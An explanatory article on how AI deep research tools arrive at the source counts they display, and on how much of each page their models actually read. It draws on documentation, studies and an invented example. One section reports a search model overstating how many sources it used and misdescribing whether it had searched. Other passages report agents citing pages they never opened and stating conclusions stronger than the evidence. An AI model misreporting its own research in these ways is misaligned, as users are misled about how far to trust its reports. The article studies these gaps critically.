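# Inflated source counts in deep research tools

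## How a deep research tool gets from a search to a report

A deep research tool is an AI product that runs many web searches on its own and writes a long, cited report. Google launched Gemini Deep Research in December 2024, OpenAI added deep research to ChatGPT in February 2025, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar feature called Research. After the user types in a question, a Gemini report usually takes five to ten minutes, according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI's new 'deep research' agent is still just a fallible tool* (2025) puts the wait for OpenAI's tool at five to 30 minutes.

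Many of these products also display a source count, which is the number of sources, websites or pages they show for a run. Web addresses pass through several stages between the first search and the finished report, and most drop out along the way. A source count can be taken at any of these stages, so two products could do the same work and display very different numbers.

### From the question to the source list

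The language model behind a deep research tool starts by planning how to break the question into smaller tasks. Both Gemini and ChatGPT let the user edit this plan before the research begins. In Anthropic's system, described in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent (a language model that uses tools in a loop) writes the plan and starts several subagents, which search for different parts of the answer at the same time.

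The model then turns each task into search queries. *Deep Research*, a survey of such systems by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), defines a task's queries as a function of the plan, the task and the evidence gathered so far, so the tool cannot choose all of its searches in advance. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) recorded 36 runs in which two agents, one built on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model, compared Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. The agents issued 450 queries in total, an average of 12.5 per run. One was "Microsoft Alphabet credit rating AAA Moody's S&P 2025".

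Each query returns a list of results. *OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for generating training data for research agents, gives the usual format of a result as a title, an address and a snippet, which is a short extract of the page. A surfaced result is an address that a search returned, whether or not anyone opened the page. Designers choose how many results a query returns. The search tool in *RE-TRAC* (2026) returns five, and other tools return more. Related queries tend to surface some of the same pages, so adding up the lists counts some addresses more than once. Sharma and Suchdev logged 3,667 result records across their 36 runs and note that one address could appear in several of them.

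The model next has to pick which pages to open. In Latent Space's *The Inventors of Deep Research*, a podcast from February 2025, the Gemini team explained that their model mainly uses two tools, one to search and one to go deeper into a particular web page. The search results give the model some idea of what each page holds, and it tends to go deeper where the information is partial or sources disagree. In the talk *How Deep Research Works*, Selvan and Sridhar (2025), two members of the same team, give the example of a user who wants the best roller coaster for children. A search turns up a list of the top ten roller coasters that doesn't say which are suitable for children, so the model has to plan further steps to find out.

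A fetched page is one that the tool requested from the web, whether or not usable text came back. A search result that the model doesn't open is not a fetched page, although the model may still have received its snippet. OpenAI's developer documentation lists running a search, opening a page and searching within a page as separate actions, so a log of a run can show which of them took place.

A fetch can fail because the server refuses the request or the page turns out to be a login form. When a page arrives, software has to separate its text from menus, scripts and styling. The Gemini team told Latent Space that they convert many pages from HTML into markdown, a lightly formatted plain text, because raw HTML contains a lot of noise. Their tool could not process images at the time, so a fact that appeared only in an image was lost even when the fetch succeeded. A parsed page is a fetched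 page whose text the tool extracted and passed to a model.

Even when a page is parsed, the model may receive only a summary or part of it. The page-visiting tool in *RE-TRAC* extracts the main text and then summarises the parts relevant to a stated goal. OpenAI's search tool for developers limits how much result text it returns during a run by default, though developers can lift the limit for research that needs to inspect many pages. The number of parsed pages is therefore an upper limit on how many the model could have read in full, and the actual number may be much lower.

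Text accumulates quickly over a run, and the tool has to condense it. Anthropic's subagents each work through their own material and send condensed findings to the lead agent. Selvan and Sridhar explain that Gemini keeps fuller information about recent tasks in the model's working context and stores selected "research notes" on older tasks, which the model can look up later. The model then checks what is still missing and may search again. Google's launch post, *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, describes a loop in which the tool finds something interesting, starts a new search based on it, and repeats this several times.

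The model starts drafting when it judges its tasks complete. The Gemini team describe a phase in which the model looks at inconsistencies between sources, makes an outline, writes a draft, critiques it and revises it. A used source is one whose content shaped something in the report, whether or not the report cites it.

A lot of relevant material is lost between reading and writing. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for deep research tools, measured this loss by running seven language models on 24 questions each and scoring both the retrieved material and the final report against the same checklist of facts drawn from Wikipedia. Of the items that the retrieved material fully covered, 47.0% were no longer fully covered in the report. This figure does not translate into a share of pages, because a source can lose half its facts and still be a used source. Used sources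 are the hardest stage to count because logs record searches and fetches but not which pages influenced a paragraph.

Citations may be added later still. A cited source is one that a statement in the report points to. In Anthropic's system, after the research loop ends, a separate component called the CitationAgent goes through the documents and the report to find where citations belong. A page can therefore shape a paragraph without being cited. Such a component could also, in principle, cite a page that supports a sentence but wasn't used to write it.

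A report can also have more citations than sources, because it can cite the same page many times. In the runs that Sharma and Suchdev recorded, the OpenAI agent's reports averaged about 17 citations each, to about seven different sources.

The last step is the source list. A listed source is any that appears in the product's source list or panel, whether or not the report cites it, so the list can include addresses dropped much earlier in the process. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the "sources" field holds every address the search retrieved and is often longer than the set of citations in the text. Selvan and Sridhar say that Gemini is meant to show all the sources it read as well as those it used in the report, since "not everything that we read is used".

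### An invented run with six possible source counts

In an invented example, a user asks whether a small town should replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The tool runs 12 searches and each returns ten results, which makes 120 surfaced results. Of these, 35 repeat an address from an earlier search, leaving 85 distinct addresses. The model opens 30 of the pages. Five give no usable text (two paywalls, two dead links and a scanned leaflet), so 25 become parsed pages. Ten of the 25 are off the subject or repeat what other pages contain, and the other 15 shape the report. The report cites 12 of them and uses the remaining three for background or to suggest a heading, without citing them.

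| Possible display | What the number counts | What happened to the addresses lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 120 sources | Surfaced results, with repeats | |
| 85 sources | Distinct surfaced results | 35 were repeats |
| 30 sources | Fetched pages | The tool never opened 55 |
| 25 sources | Parsed pages | 5 gave no usable text |
| 15 sources | Used sources | 10 added nothing to the report |
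| 12 sources | Cited sources | 3 shaped the report without a citation |

Each of the six displays would be accurate under some meaning of the word "source", and the largest is ten times the smallest. Removing the repeats helps less than one might expect, because 85 is still about seven times 12. The biggest single loss is the 55 addresses that surfaced in a search and that the tool never opened. (That the run has 12 searches and 12 cited sources is a coincidence.)

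In measured runs, deep research tools retrieve far more pages than they cite. Huang and colleagues logged every step for seven models that researched 144 questions each, using a fixed copy of Wikipedia in place of the live web. With the model GLM 5.2, an average run made 11.6 searches, retrieved 119 distinct pages, made 27.9 calls to open a page and produced a report with 19.9 valid citation markers, some of which may point to the same page. Gemma 4 31B made nearly as many searches (10.8) but retrieved 55 pages, made 9.3 calls to open one and left 7.8 markers. The number of searches is therefore a poor guide to how many pages a run retrieves, opens or cites. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) reports averages of 5.5 searches, 110.5 distinct addresses visited and 19.6 citations for its first round of reports with GPT-4.1-mini.

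In a real run, unlike the invented one, a group of addresses need not sit wholly inside the group above it. The Anthropic agent in the study by Sharma and Suchdev had a tool for fetching pages in all 18 of its runs but never used it. It wrote its reports from the search results alone, citing an average of 35 different sources per report without fetching any of them. (The agent was a model with search tools, and Anthropic's own Research product may behave differently.) A tool can also follow a link from one page to another that was never a surfaced result.

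### Where users meet the numbers

Source counts appear at several points. Tools often display their progress during a run. Gemini shows the websites it is reading in real time, and when the Gemini team demonstrated the product to Latent Space, one of the hosts noticed 36 websites near the start and asked how the tool had ranked them. When the run ends, some products print a line above the report with the time taken and a source count.

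The finished report usually comes with a source panel. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT provides a "sources used" section for checking references and a separate activity history that shows how the research progressed. The report itself may also contain a reference list, which is included when the user exports the text. Someone who receives the exported document may therefore see only that list, while the person who ran the search saw a larger source count on the screen.

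Companies also publish numbers in their advertising, before any run takes place. Google's product page, *Gemini Deep Research*, advertises a tool that can browse "up to hundreds of websites". Outside accounts have repeated such figures. For example, the University of Sydney article said that OpenAI's tool "autonomously browses hundreds of sources". In the invented run, "browses" could describe either the 85 addresses or the 30 pages that the tool opened. A user can also learn little about a particular report from an advertised upper limit.

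Users can seldom tell from the displays which stage a number belongs to. *InterDeepResearch* (2026), which drew on comments from users of deep research systems, found that most commercial products show some of the research process, but that the displays are "typically simplified and incomplete". One participant said it was very cumbersome to trace a conclusion to its source and then to the relevant passage.

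Whether a product's source count misleads depends on which stage it counts and what people take it to mean. Suppose the invented run ends with the line "85 sources". A user would be right to conclude that the tool searched widely. But the text of only 25 pages reached the model, so a user who concludes that the tool read 85 pages has overestimated the number by more than three times.

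## What the displayed numbers count

The help pages for ChatGPT's deep research, Gemini Deep Research and Claude's Research feature do not define the source counts shown on screen, such as "85 sources". Companies give more detail in their documentation for developers who use the same models through an API (application programming interface), but the wording sometimes fits two stages. For most of the numbers that ordinary users see, one can only infer which stage they count from the look of the display, remarks by staff and outside tests.

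### OpenAI

In its developer documentation page *Web search*, OpenAI describes the "sources" field in two different ways. It first presents the field as a way to view "all URLs retrieved during a web search", then in the next sentence calls it "the complete list of URLs the model consulted when forming its response". In the invented run about electric buses, the searches retrieved 85 distinct URLs and the model opened 30 of the pages. Few people would say that the model consulted a page it never opened, although the word could be stretched to cover reading a snippet.

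The technical details on the same page favour the first description. OpenAI's sample code collects sources only from a run's search actions, not from its "open_page" or "find_in_page" actions, and the Ruby version explicitly skips all other actions. If the field listed pages the model had opened, they would probably appear under "open_page", so the field most likely lists surfaced results.

An outside test supports this. In March 2026, the Agent Ecosystem Testing project sent OpenAI's API a set of questions for *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw* and counted the entries in the "sources" field. The count was 12 whenever a search ran without an error, even when the testers changed the setting for how much material from the results reaches the model. A model that was choosing which pages to open would be very unlikely to open exactly 12 for every question, so 12 was probably the number of results that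 the search tool returned. The tests were small, with three complete runs and very short answers, and a long research task with many searches would produce a higher total.

That total could include repeats. OpenAI's sample code goes through the search calls one at a time and prints every source without removing duplicates. A developer who counted the printed lines for the invented run would get 120 sources instead of 85, unless OpenAI already removes repeats between calls, which the documentation does not mention. Some entries in the field are live feeds of sports, weather and financial data rather than web pages, with labels such as "oai-weather".

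The response lists citations separately, each with an address, a title and its position in the text. OpenAI says these inline citations show "only the most relevant references".

The log records each type of action separately, so a developer can already make a finer count than the "sources" field gives. For the invented run, the log would show 12 search actions, at least 30 "open_page" actions (more if the model opened a page twice) and citations to 12 different addresses. The total should exclude "find_in_page" actions, since they are searches within a page. Parsed pages would be harder to count, because OpenAI does not describe any marker for a page that opened without usable text. The method works only for reasoning models, because other models do not support the two page actions. For research runs, OpenAI promises developers a record of all intermediate steps, including web search calls,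 in its *Introduction to the Deep Research API*.

People who use ChatGPT itself get less information. OpenAI's help page does not explain what qualifies a source for the "sources used" section. OpenAI's launch announcement used the same phrase for something else, a sidebar that appears once the research starts. No report exists at that point, so "sources used" in the sidebar cannot have meant cited sources.

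Outside descriptions of the ChatGPT panel conflict. MacRumors (2026), covering a February 2026 redesign, calls the right-hand column of the report view "a list of citations", but two posts on OpenAI's developer forum suggest that the panel lists more than that. In *Getting the real sources from API*, a developer complains that the API's annotations contain only the addresses in the answer, whereas ChatGPT in the browser seems to show others that the answer never links to. (The post is about web search in general and may not apply to deep research.) In *Deep Research sourcing unrelated random Ads*, a user who wanted the tool to stay inside a Google Drive folder reports that the Sources panel included unrelated outside websites. Each post is a single anecdote, and the interface has changed over time, so they don't establish what else the panel holds, but they make it risky to assume that it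 holds only cited sources.

The displayed number can also change suddenly for reasons that users cannot see. Searchable, a marketing firm that tracks how ChatGPT treats more than 5,000 brands, reports in *ChatGPT's research depth doubled* that the number of pages ChatGPT showed as consulted rose from 11.6 to 22.5 per answer on August 8, 2026. Despite the title, the firm leaves open whether ChatGPT began doing more research or only disclosing more of it. The figures cover ChatGPT's answers in general, not deep research reports. Still, anyone who used the count to compare answers from July and September could not have told whether the amount of research had changed.

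### Google Gemini

Selvan and Sridhar described a list of sources read in their 2025 talk. In the invented run, that list would have 25 entries, and the list of sources used would have 15, or 12 if "used" meant "cited". They also said the unused pages are worth keeping because they stay in the model's context for follow-up questions. A page that contributed nothing to the report could therefore still affect a later answer in the same chat.

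Google's pages do not confirm that the interface still shows both lists. On the Gemini help page, Google says that Gemini "analyzes many sources" but mentions neither list. On a page for business customers, Google promises that "every source is linked as a citation in the report". This contradicts what Selvan and Sridhar said if "source" means any page that Gemini read. The promise is true by definition if the word means only pages that the report cites, but then it does not cover pages that Gemini read and the report left out.

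*Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) agrees with the talk on this point. Its evaluators followed the research process in Google's and OpenAI's tools and found that both looked at many relevant sources, but that Google's often left many of them out of the report. So the gap between sources read and sources cited still existed in 2025. Whether users can now see the omitted sources in a separate list is undocumented.

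Exported reports seem to contain only the shorter list. *Assessing Gemini Deep Research With 2.5 Pro*, by the market research firm Cottrill Research, describes a works-cited list at the end of the exported document, with each entry linked to a superscript number in the text. The list in one report, on tariff-monitoring software, had 74 entries.

A 2026 guide by AI Toolbox describes the live list of websites that Gemini shows during a run. Each row has the site's icon and name, the page's title or topic, and a status. The guide puts a typical run at 30 to 60 websites but gives no data for this range, and Cottrill Research's example has more, with 74 entries. Selvan and Sridhar, two members of the team, spoke of the websites Gemini is "browsing" and of users who pushed the number into the thousands to see how many it could read. Their wording suggests that the live number counts fetched pages,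 but this is an inference, and it doesn't settle whether pages that failed to load are also counted.

### xAI's Grok

xAI, the maker of the Grok models, documents its longer list more openly than the other companies. xAI's *Citations*, a developer page last updated in August 2026, separates "All Citations" from "Inline Citations". The first is a list of addresses for every source that the agent "encountered" while searching, and the API returns it by default. xAI warns that the agent may examine a source, decide that it isn't relevant enough and still leave its address in the list, "for transparency". Inline citations are links within the text, and the model decides when and where to include them.

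In the invented run, All Citations would therefore include the ten parsed pages that added nothing to the report. Whether it would include the 55 addresses that the model never opened is less clear. The word "encountered" suggests that it would, but xAI's only example is a source that the agent examined. xAI also says the list comes from successful tool executions, which might exclude pages that failed to load. But a search that returns addresses is also a successful execution, so unopened addresses could still count. The total under this definition could be anywhere from 25 to 85.

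The name adds to the confusion, because most people would expect a citation to be a reference in the text. A developer who printed the length of this list as "85 citations" would be following xAI's terminology, yet the text might cite only 12 sources. Counting the annotations that come with an answer can mislead in a similar way, because they record different things depending on whether inline citations are switched on. If they are, the annotations record the links in the text. Otherwise, there may still be annotations, but they list sources the agent encountered during its search and have no positions in the text.

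The inline numbers are more dependable. They start at 1 and rise in sequence, and a source cited again keeps its original number, so the highest number in the text is the number of different sources cited.

A company that charges by the source has to define what counts as one, so its bills could provide a reliable source count. xAI's *Pricing* lists charges of this kind only for searches of the social network X, at $5 per 1,000 posts and $10 per 1,000 profiles. Every post a search returns counts, including parent posts and quoted posts. If a search returns ten posts and each quotes another, xAI charges 10 cents for 20 posts. xAI calls these items "fetched", but they correspond to surfaced results, because the charge applies whether or not the answer draws on them. Web searches cost $5 per 1,000 calls, however many addresses a call returns. OpenAI charges for search actions, so its bills don't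 count web sources either.

These definitions are for developers. They do not cover any number that the Grok app shows to its own users.

### Perplexity, Claude and Asta

Perplexity says in a help article that its AI search engine's Research mode performs dozens of searches and "reads hundreds of sources" in two to four minutes. (The article probably dates from 2025, since it lists Claude Sonnet 3.7 among the available models.) Even 200 sources in four minutes would be 50 a minute. This is possible because software can request many pages at once, but the article does not specify whether "reads" means opening each page or only receiving a snippet of it.

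The displayed number can be much larger than the number of sources cited. The author of a United Nations University article asked Perplexity's tool for a report comparing Grok 3 with rival models and restricted the search to scholarly papers. The tool scanned 120 academic websites and cited eight sources, none of which the author judged relevant. This was one test of an early version, and restricting the search probably made good sources harder to find. "Scanned" is the author's word, and could mean either that the sites appeared in search results or that the tool fetched their pages.

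Anthropic's help page, *Use research on Claude*, makes no numerical claim. It says that Claude runs multiple searches that build on each other and delivers "easy-to-check citations". It also warns that research can use up a subscriber's limits faster because Claude retrieves multiple sources, but it does not define a retrieved source or explain any total. This omission matters because a model can write a cited report without opening a page, as the Anthropic agent in Sharma and Suchdev's study did.

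A single research tool can produce several different counts for the same question. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) tabulates these counts, question by question, for Asta, a scholarly research assistant from the nonprofit Ai2. One question in computer science and sociology produced 252 passages, 19 abstracts, 24 relevant papers, nine cited papers and 35 citations in the text. An interface could display any of the first four as the number of sources, and the largest is 28 times the smallest.

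For a second question, in sociology and education, the search stage marked 30 papers as relevant, but the report cited 42. Reports cited more papers than the search stage had marked as relevant for half of the questions. According to the study, this happens because Asta continues to add and discard publications while it writes the report. A count from the middle of the process can therefore be lower or higher than the number of cited sources.

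### Websites, pages and duplicates

Even when the stage is clear, the number depends on the unit. Google's live display refers to websites, and OpenAI's field contains addresses. If a tool opens four pages on one government site, the total could go up by one or four.

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations by AI systems, counted source pages and websites separately for AI Overviews, the short AI answers that Google places above its search results. Like deep research reports, AI Overviews have citations in the text and a separate source panel. Across 121 answers with at least one source, the text cited an average of 5.83 pages from 4.92 websites, and the panel showed an average of 7.17 pages from 5.79 websites. The panel included every page cited in the text. Its average page count was about 46% higher than the average number of websites cited in the text.

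Counting by address can also inflate the total, because the same document can have several addresses. *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* (2026) tested AI research tools on a standard task and screened their sources for duplicates, most of which had identical content under different addresses. Removing the duplicates cut ChatGPT's sources from 17 to nine but Perplexity's only from 71 to 68, so no standard discount would correct for them. DeepSeek, another chatbot in the comparison, gave no sources because the task did not ask for any.

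### Advertised figures

Advertisements for these tools often use the word "hundreds", but they apply it to different stages of the research. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise at launch that deep research would "find, analyse, and synthesize hundreds of online sources". Synthesising sources means combining them in the result, so taken literally, OpenAI promised that the tool would use hundreds of sources.

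The same paper reports running one prompt several times through three tools. ChatGPT cited 15 to 25 papers per run, Gemini 23 to 44 and Claude 33 to 44. These figures are compatible with OpenAI's promise of hundreds of sources, because the prompt asked only for research articles and a tool can use a source without citing it. But readers can check only the papers ChatGPT cites, so they can't verify that it used hundreds.

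OpenAI's more recent descriptions are vaguer. An OpenAI Academy tutorial updated in September 2026 describes an agent that can "scan many sources", and the phrase "many sources" also appears on the current help page. A claim without a figure is less likely to be wrong, but users can't tell from it how many sources to expect.

Google has used "hundreds" for at least two stages. On the Gemini Deep Research product page, "hundreds of websites" sounds like fetched pages. Google also says there that Gemini can process "hundreds of pages of content" over a research session. That sounds like parsed pages, but "pages of content" could also refer to length, and a session can include follow-up questions as well as the first report. In a Pixel phone advertisement on its online store, Google offers to save customers from "sifting through up to hundreds of search results", which are surfaced results,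 the earliest stage.

### Counts that the model writes itself

A source count can also appear in the text of a language model's answer, such as "I reviewed 12 sources." The model can generate this number like the rest of the text, without using a counter, so it may not match anything in the log.

Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, ChatGPT-interpreted* compared a model's statements about its sources with the citations in the same answers. The testers ran eight prompts three times each on a small OpenAI search model and asked it to describe what it had retrieved. One answer gave a count of "10 sources" but cited one. Another, to an open-ended research question, gave a count of "12 distinct sources" but cited only a YouTube video. The testers concluded that the model often overstated its inline citations.

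The model may have been counting the results it received (surfaced results), while the testers were counting cited sources, so the comparison does not show that the model made the numbers up. In the project's other set of tests, each successful search returned exactly 12 sources, the same number that the model gave for the research question. This may be a coincidence, since the two sets of tests used different APIs. The API used for the model's statements has no "sources" field, so the testers could not check how many results the model had received.

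The model also did not reliably report whether it had searched at all. In one run it said it had answered a factual question from memory, yet the answer cited Britannica. When the testers asked for live data, two of the three answers gave accurate bitcoin prices without citing anything. OpenAI has since shut this model down, and the project did not test a full deep research tool. The results are still a reason to look for a log or a list before relying on a number in the text.

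Models can also describe their research without giving a number. In Cottrill Research's test, Gemini presented the sources it had consulted as part of "a multi-pronged approach used to ensure comprehensive coverage". This phrase would be harder to disprove from the log than a wrong number.

### Labels and stages by product

| Product | Label or number | Stage it counts | Does the provider document it? |
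|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research | "Sources used" section | Unclear: cited sources, or a longer list | The label, but not its meaning |
| OpenAI API | "sources" field | Most likely surfaced results | Yes, with two conflicting descriptions |
| OpenAI API | Inline citations | Cited sources, with possible repeats | Yes |
| Gemini Deep Research | Live list of websites | Probably fetched pages | No; inferred from remarks by staff |
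| Gemini Deep Research | Lists of sources read and sources used | Parsed pages; used or cited sources | Only in a talk from 2025 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Works-cited list in the exported report | Cited sources | No; observed by Cottrill Research |
| Claude Research | No total on the help page | Unknown | No |
| Perplexity Research | "Reads hundreds of sources" | Unclear: anything from surfaced results to parsed pages | The claim, but not its meaning |
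| xAI API | "All Citations" | Everything "encountered": surfaced results or parsed pages | Yes, but the wording fits both |
| xAI API | Highest inline citation number | Cited sources, without repeats | Yes |
| xAI API | Posts and profiles on the bill for X searches | Surfaced results | Yes |
| Any chatbot | A number in the text of the answer | Unknown | No |

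## Search results that were never read

In the invented run about electric buses, the tool parsed only 25 of the 120 search results and never opened most of the other 95.

### Results the tool never opened

Logs that record searches and page openings separately show how few results a tool may open. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, gave six language models one tool to search and another to open documents. The models had to answer 830 difficult questions from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and each search returned five results with snippets. The median run had 14 to 33 searches, depending on the model, but only one to three openings. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 found an average of 60.5 different documents per question and opened 1.2.

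The table compares these figures with averages from two studies discussed earlier and with the invented run.

| Agent | Study | Searches | Addresses surfaced | Page openings | Addresses surfaced per opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | Huang and colleagues | 11.6 | 119 | 27.9 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Huang and colleagues | 10.8 | 55 | 9.3 | 5.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Liu and Zhu | 27 | 60.5 | 1.2 | 50 |
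| Anthropic agent | Sharma and Suchdev | 11.3 | 105, with repeats | 0 | No openings |
| Invented run | | 12 | 85 | 30 | 2.8 |

The invented run turns out to be generous, since the tool in it opened more than a third of its addresses. Part of the spread comes from the tasks. Liu and Zhu's questions have short answers, such as the name of a bird, so an agent can stop once it finds the fact, whereas a report needs more material. Their snippets could also run to 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words, which makes opening a page less necessary. (A token is a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word.)

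Models that write reports from the live web also leave many pages unopened, including pages they cite. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, checked this on 65 research questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19%), and 45 of its 65 reports cited no page it had opened. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 opened 12 of the 1,277 pages it cited (about 1%).

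The same study found that page openings are easy to undercount. Many openings in OpenAI's log appeared inside the results of other calls, so a developer who counted only the separate page actions would have missed about three quarters of the openings.

Skipping results is often sensible, because many are irrelevant and opening a page takes time and uses up the model's context window. A low number of opened pages can therefore reflect good choices. In Liu and Zhu's study, the three largest models opened fewer than two documents per question on average, and roughly 80% or more of those were relevant. Tongyi DeepResearch opened the most, at 3.8 per question, and only about half were relevant.

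An unread search result can mean that the agent missed evidence it needed. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested whether agents would adopt a wrong hint, and the model Qwen3.5 did so in ten runs. The page with the key evidence appeared in its search results in eight of these runs, but it opened the page in only three. Ten runs are too few to estimate a rate, but a count of search results would have included that page all eight times.

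A high count of surfaced results could even result from shallow reading. An agent that cannot get a detail from a page has to search again, and each extra search can add addresses to the total. *Fetch-then-Explore* (2026) compared versions of an agent that differed in their access to pages. On a test of hard-to-find facts, the version that saw only snippets issued 70 to 101 queries, depending on the model, while versions that could open pages issued 58 to 81.

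### Repeats and duplicate addresses

Repeats become more common as a run goes on, because later queries tend to resemble earlier ones. *ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 recorded runs of a research agent whose searches each returned ten results. The average number of new results fell from ten in the first search to 7.6 in the second, 6.6 in the third and 3.9 from the eighth onward. At these rates, the 12 searches in the invented run would return perhaps 60 to 75 different addresses instead of 85.

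Exact repeats are easy to remove, but two addresses for the same page may differ by a tracking code or a final slash. Singha Roy and colleagues removed such differences before counting, and also merged the addresses of a paper's abstract page and its PDF. This avoids counting one paper twice, but the merged entry no longer shows whether the model had the abstract page, which may be 200 words long, or the PDF, which may be 10,000.

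Duplicates can also appear on the user's screen. The user who complained in *Deep Research sourcing unrelated random Ads* counted three entries for the same Dell software page and two for the official website of the town of Apex, North Carolina.

### Pages that fail to load

A source count can include requests that failed because of a paywall, a block on automated visitors or a dead link. *LongSearchEval* (2026), which tested 16 models on web search tasks, includes unsuccessful calls in its tool-use figures. A product that counted its requests the same way would include failures in its total.

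An outsider cannot measure the failure rate just by visiting the addresses later. In DeepTRACE, an audit of AI search and research tools, the auditors could not read the pages at about 15% of the listed addresses, but the tools may have failed on a larger or smaller share. A publisher may admit one company's software and block another's, and a page may disappear between the run and the audit. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, a study of research tools, by using the page text saved in each run's log. They chose not to fetch the pages again because of paywalls, changing content and inconsistent results across crawlers.

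A login form or a cookie notice contains text, so software can extract it and pass it to the model as if it were the article. The page would then meet the definition of a parsed page although the model received none of the article. Conversely, OpenAI lets developers restrict its search tool to cached and indexed content, and the model might then receive the text of a page that no longer exists on the web.

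### How token limits cut pages short

The model may receive only part of a page that loads properly. OpenAI's search tool for developers has two settings that affect this. The first, search_context_size, controls how much material from the search results the model receives. OpenAI recommends "low" for looking up a few details, "medium" as a default and "high" for answers that may need more detail. The setting does not fix an exact number of tokens or guarantee a number of sources.

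The second, return_token_budget, sets the cap on search content for a whole run. A long run may stop when it reaches the default cap. Choosing "unlimited" removes the cap but can increase cost and delay.

Even without the cap, the model can't hold everything at once. OpenAI limits the context window for web search, the amount of text the model can work with at one time, to 128,000 tokens. If the 85 distinct pages in the invented run shared that window equally, each would get about 1,500 tokens, or roughly 1,100 words. With 200 pages, each would get 640 tokens, or less than 500 words. Condensing earlier pages makes room for more, but then the model no longer has their full text when it writes.

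In Agent Ecosystem Testing's runs, the number of web addresses stayed at 12 whatever the search_context_size setting, so the same count can accompany very different amounts of text.

Models can read little text in a run. In *LongSearchEval*, they opened an average of 7.7 to 18.4 different pages per run, depending on the model, and read an average of 4,780 to 48,020 characters. The model that read the least therefore got at most about 620 characters per opened page, roughly a paragraph, while the model that read the most got at most about 6,200, or around 1,000 words. These are averages, so a run may have included one long document and several pages that returned almost nothing.

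### Moonshot's figures for Kimi-Researcher

Moonshot AI's published figures for its deep research product, Kimi-Researcher, are hard to reconcile. According to the company's *Kimi Deep Research Overview*, an average task uses 74 search keywords and finds 206 web addresses. The model then selects the "top 3.2% of content" by quality, and the finished report cites about 26 sources.

Moonshot does not define the percentage. If it referred to pages, the model would keep fewer than seven of the 206 addresses found, but the report cites 26, or about 13%. The percentage may instead describe a share of the text, such as the passages kept from a larger number of pages.

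Moonshot AI also uses different verbs for what seems to be the same number. In its launch post, *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), the company says the agent "explores over 200 URLs per task", which suggests that it opens them. In the overview, the company describes the agent as "finding" 206. Both pages give an average of 23 reasoning steps per task, so the agent would have to open about nine URLs per step to open them all. It could do this in parallel, but a search can return nine URLs at once with much less work, so the number most likely counts search results.

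### A drop in displayed sources in September 2025

If a product displays all the results its searches return as sources, its source count can change when a search supplier returns more or fewer results. *The num=100 Effect* (Yesilyurt, 2025) described what may have been such a case. Yesilyurt, a blogger who works at the marketing firm Peec AI, ran a small deep research test on September 16, 2025. ChatGPT showed 19 sources, down from more than 40 in a test two months earlier. Perplexity showed 20, down from about 52, while Claude's count had not dropped much.

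The post links the drop to Google's removal of an option to load 100 search results on one page by adding "num=100" to the search address. The evidence for this link is weak. Yesilyurt compared a handful of runs and does not state whether the questions were the same, and a narrower question could by itself produce fewer sources. The post also suggests that stricter filtering, limits on tokens or output, or cost savings could have caused the drop, or that the tools were fetching as many pages as before and displaying fewer. The test also does not establish that ChatGPT or Perplexity took its results from Google.

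If the link did hold, it would show that the displayed count depended on how many results each search returned. If each search in the invented run returned five results instead of ten, the number of surfaced results would fall from 120 to 60. The model could still open the same 30 pages and write the same report, as long as those pages all ranked in the top five. A user who saw the displayed count halve would probably conclude that the tool had done less research.

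### What counts as reading a page

Even a complete log would leave some cases debatable, such as a page the model saw only as a snippet. It is reasonable to count such a page as consulted, because snippets supply much of the evidence that models use. In Liu and Zhu's study, snippets made up 66% to 85% of the text in the models' working context, while opened documents made up 2% to 16%. The most accurate model still answered 74.1% of the questions correctly. Snippets also help a model decide what to skip. When *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) removed 25-token snippets from its agent's search results, accuracy fell by 2.9 to 6.8 percentage points.

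Few people would claim to have read an article after seeing one short extract. The snippets that GPT-5.6 Luna worked from had a median length of 585 characters, or around 100 words, so they would probably omit a limitation stated further down the page. Singha Roy and colleagues tested whether this matters by giving models the full text of the documents that their own reports had cited. The share of Luna's conclusions that were materially stronger than the evidence fell from 29% to 23%, and Claude Sonnet 5's share fell from 61% to 51%. When the researchers also told the models to match their conclusions to the evidence, the shares fell to 12% for Luna and 25% for Sonnet.

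A page can clearly be a used source even if the model saw only its snippet, but calling that page "read" goes too far. If seeing a snippet counted as reading, all 85 addresses in the invented run would count as pages read, including those the model dismissed at a glance.

The distinction is harder to draw when a search service returns long extracts. A 380-word extract may contain an entire short news item, and it seems arbitrary to say the model didn't read the item just because it never opened the page. This could affect the low figures for Claude. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so Singha Roy and colleagues could count full-page fetches but could not see how much text the searches returned. The addresses "visited" in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* may also mix search results with opened pages. They average 20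 per search, which looks more like whole batches of results than pages chosen one at a time.

The objection to counting long extracts as read is that even a long extract contains only the passages the search service matched to the query, and doesn't show what was left out. If every result comes with a long extract, counting them all as read also removes any difference between searching widely and reading widely. Measuring how much of each page the model received would be more informative than recording whether it opened the page.

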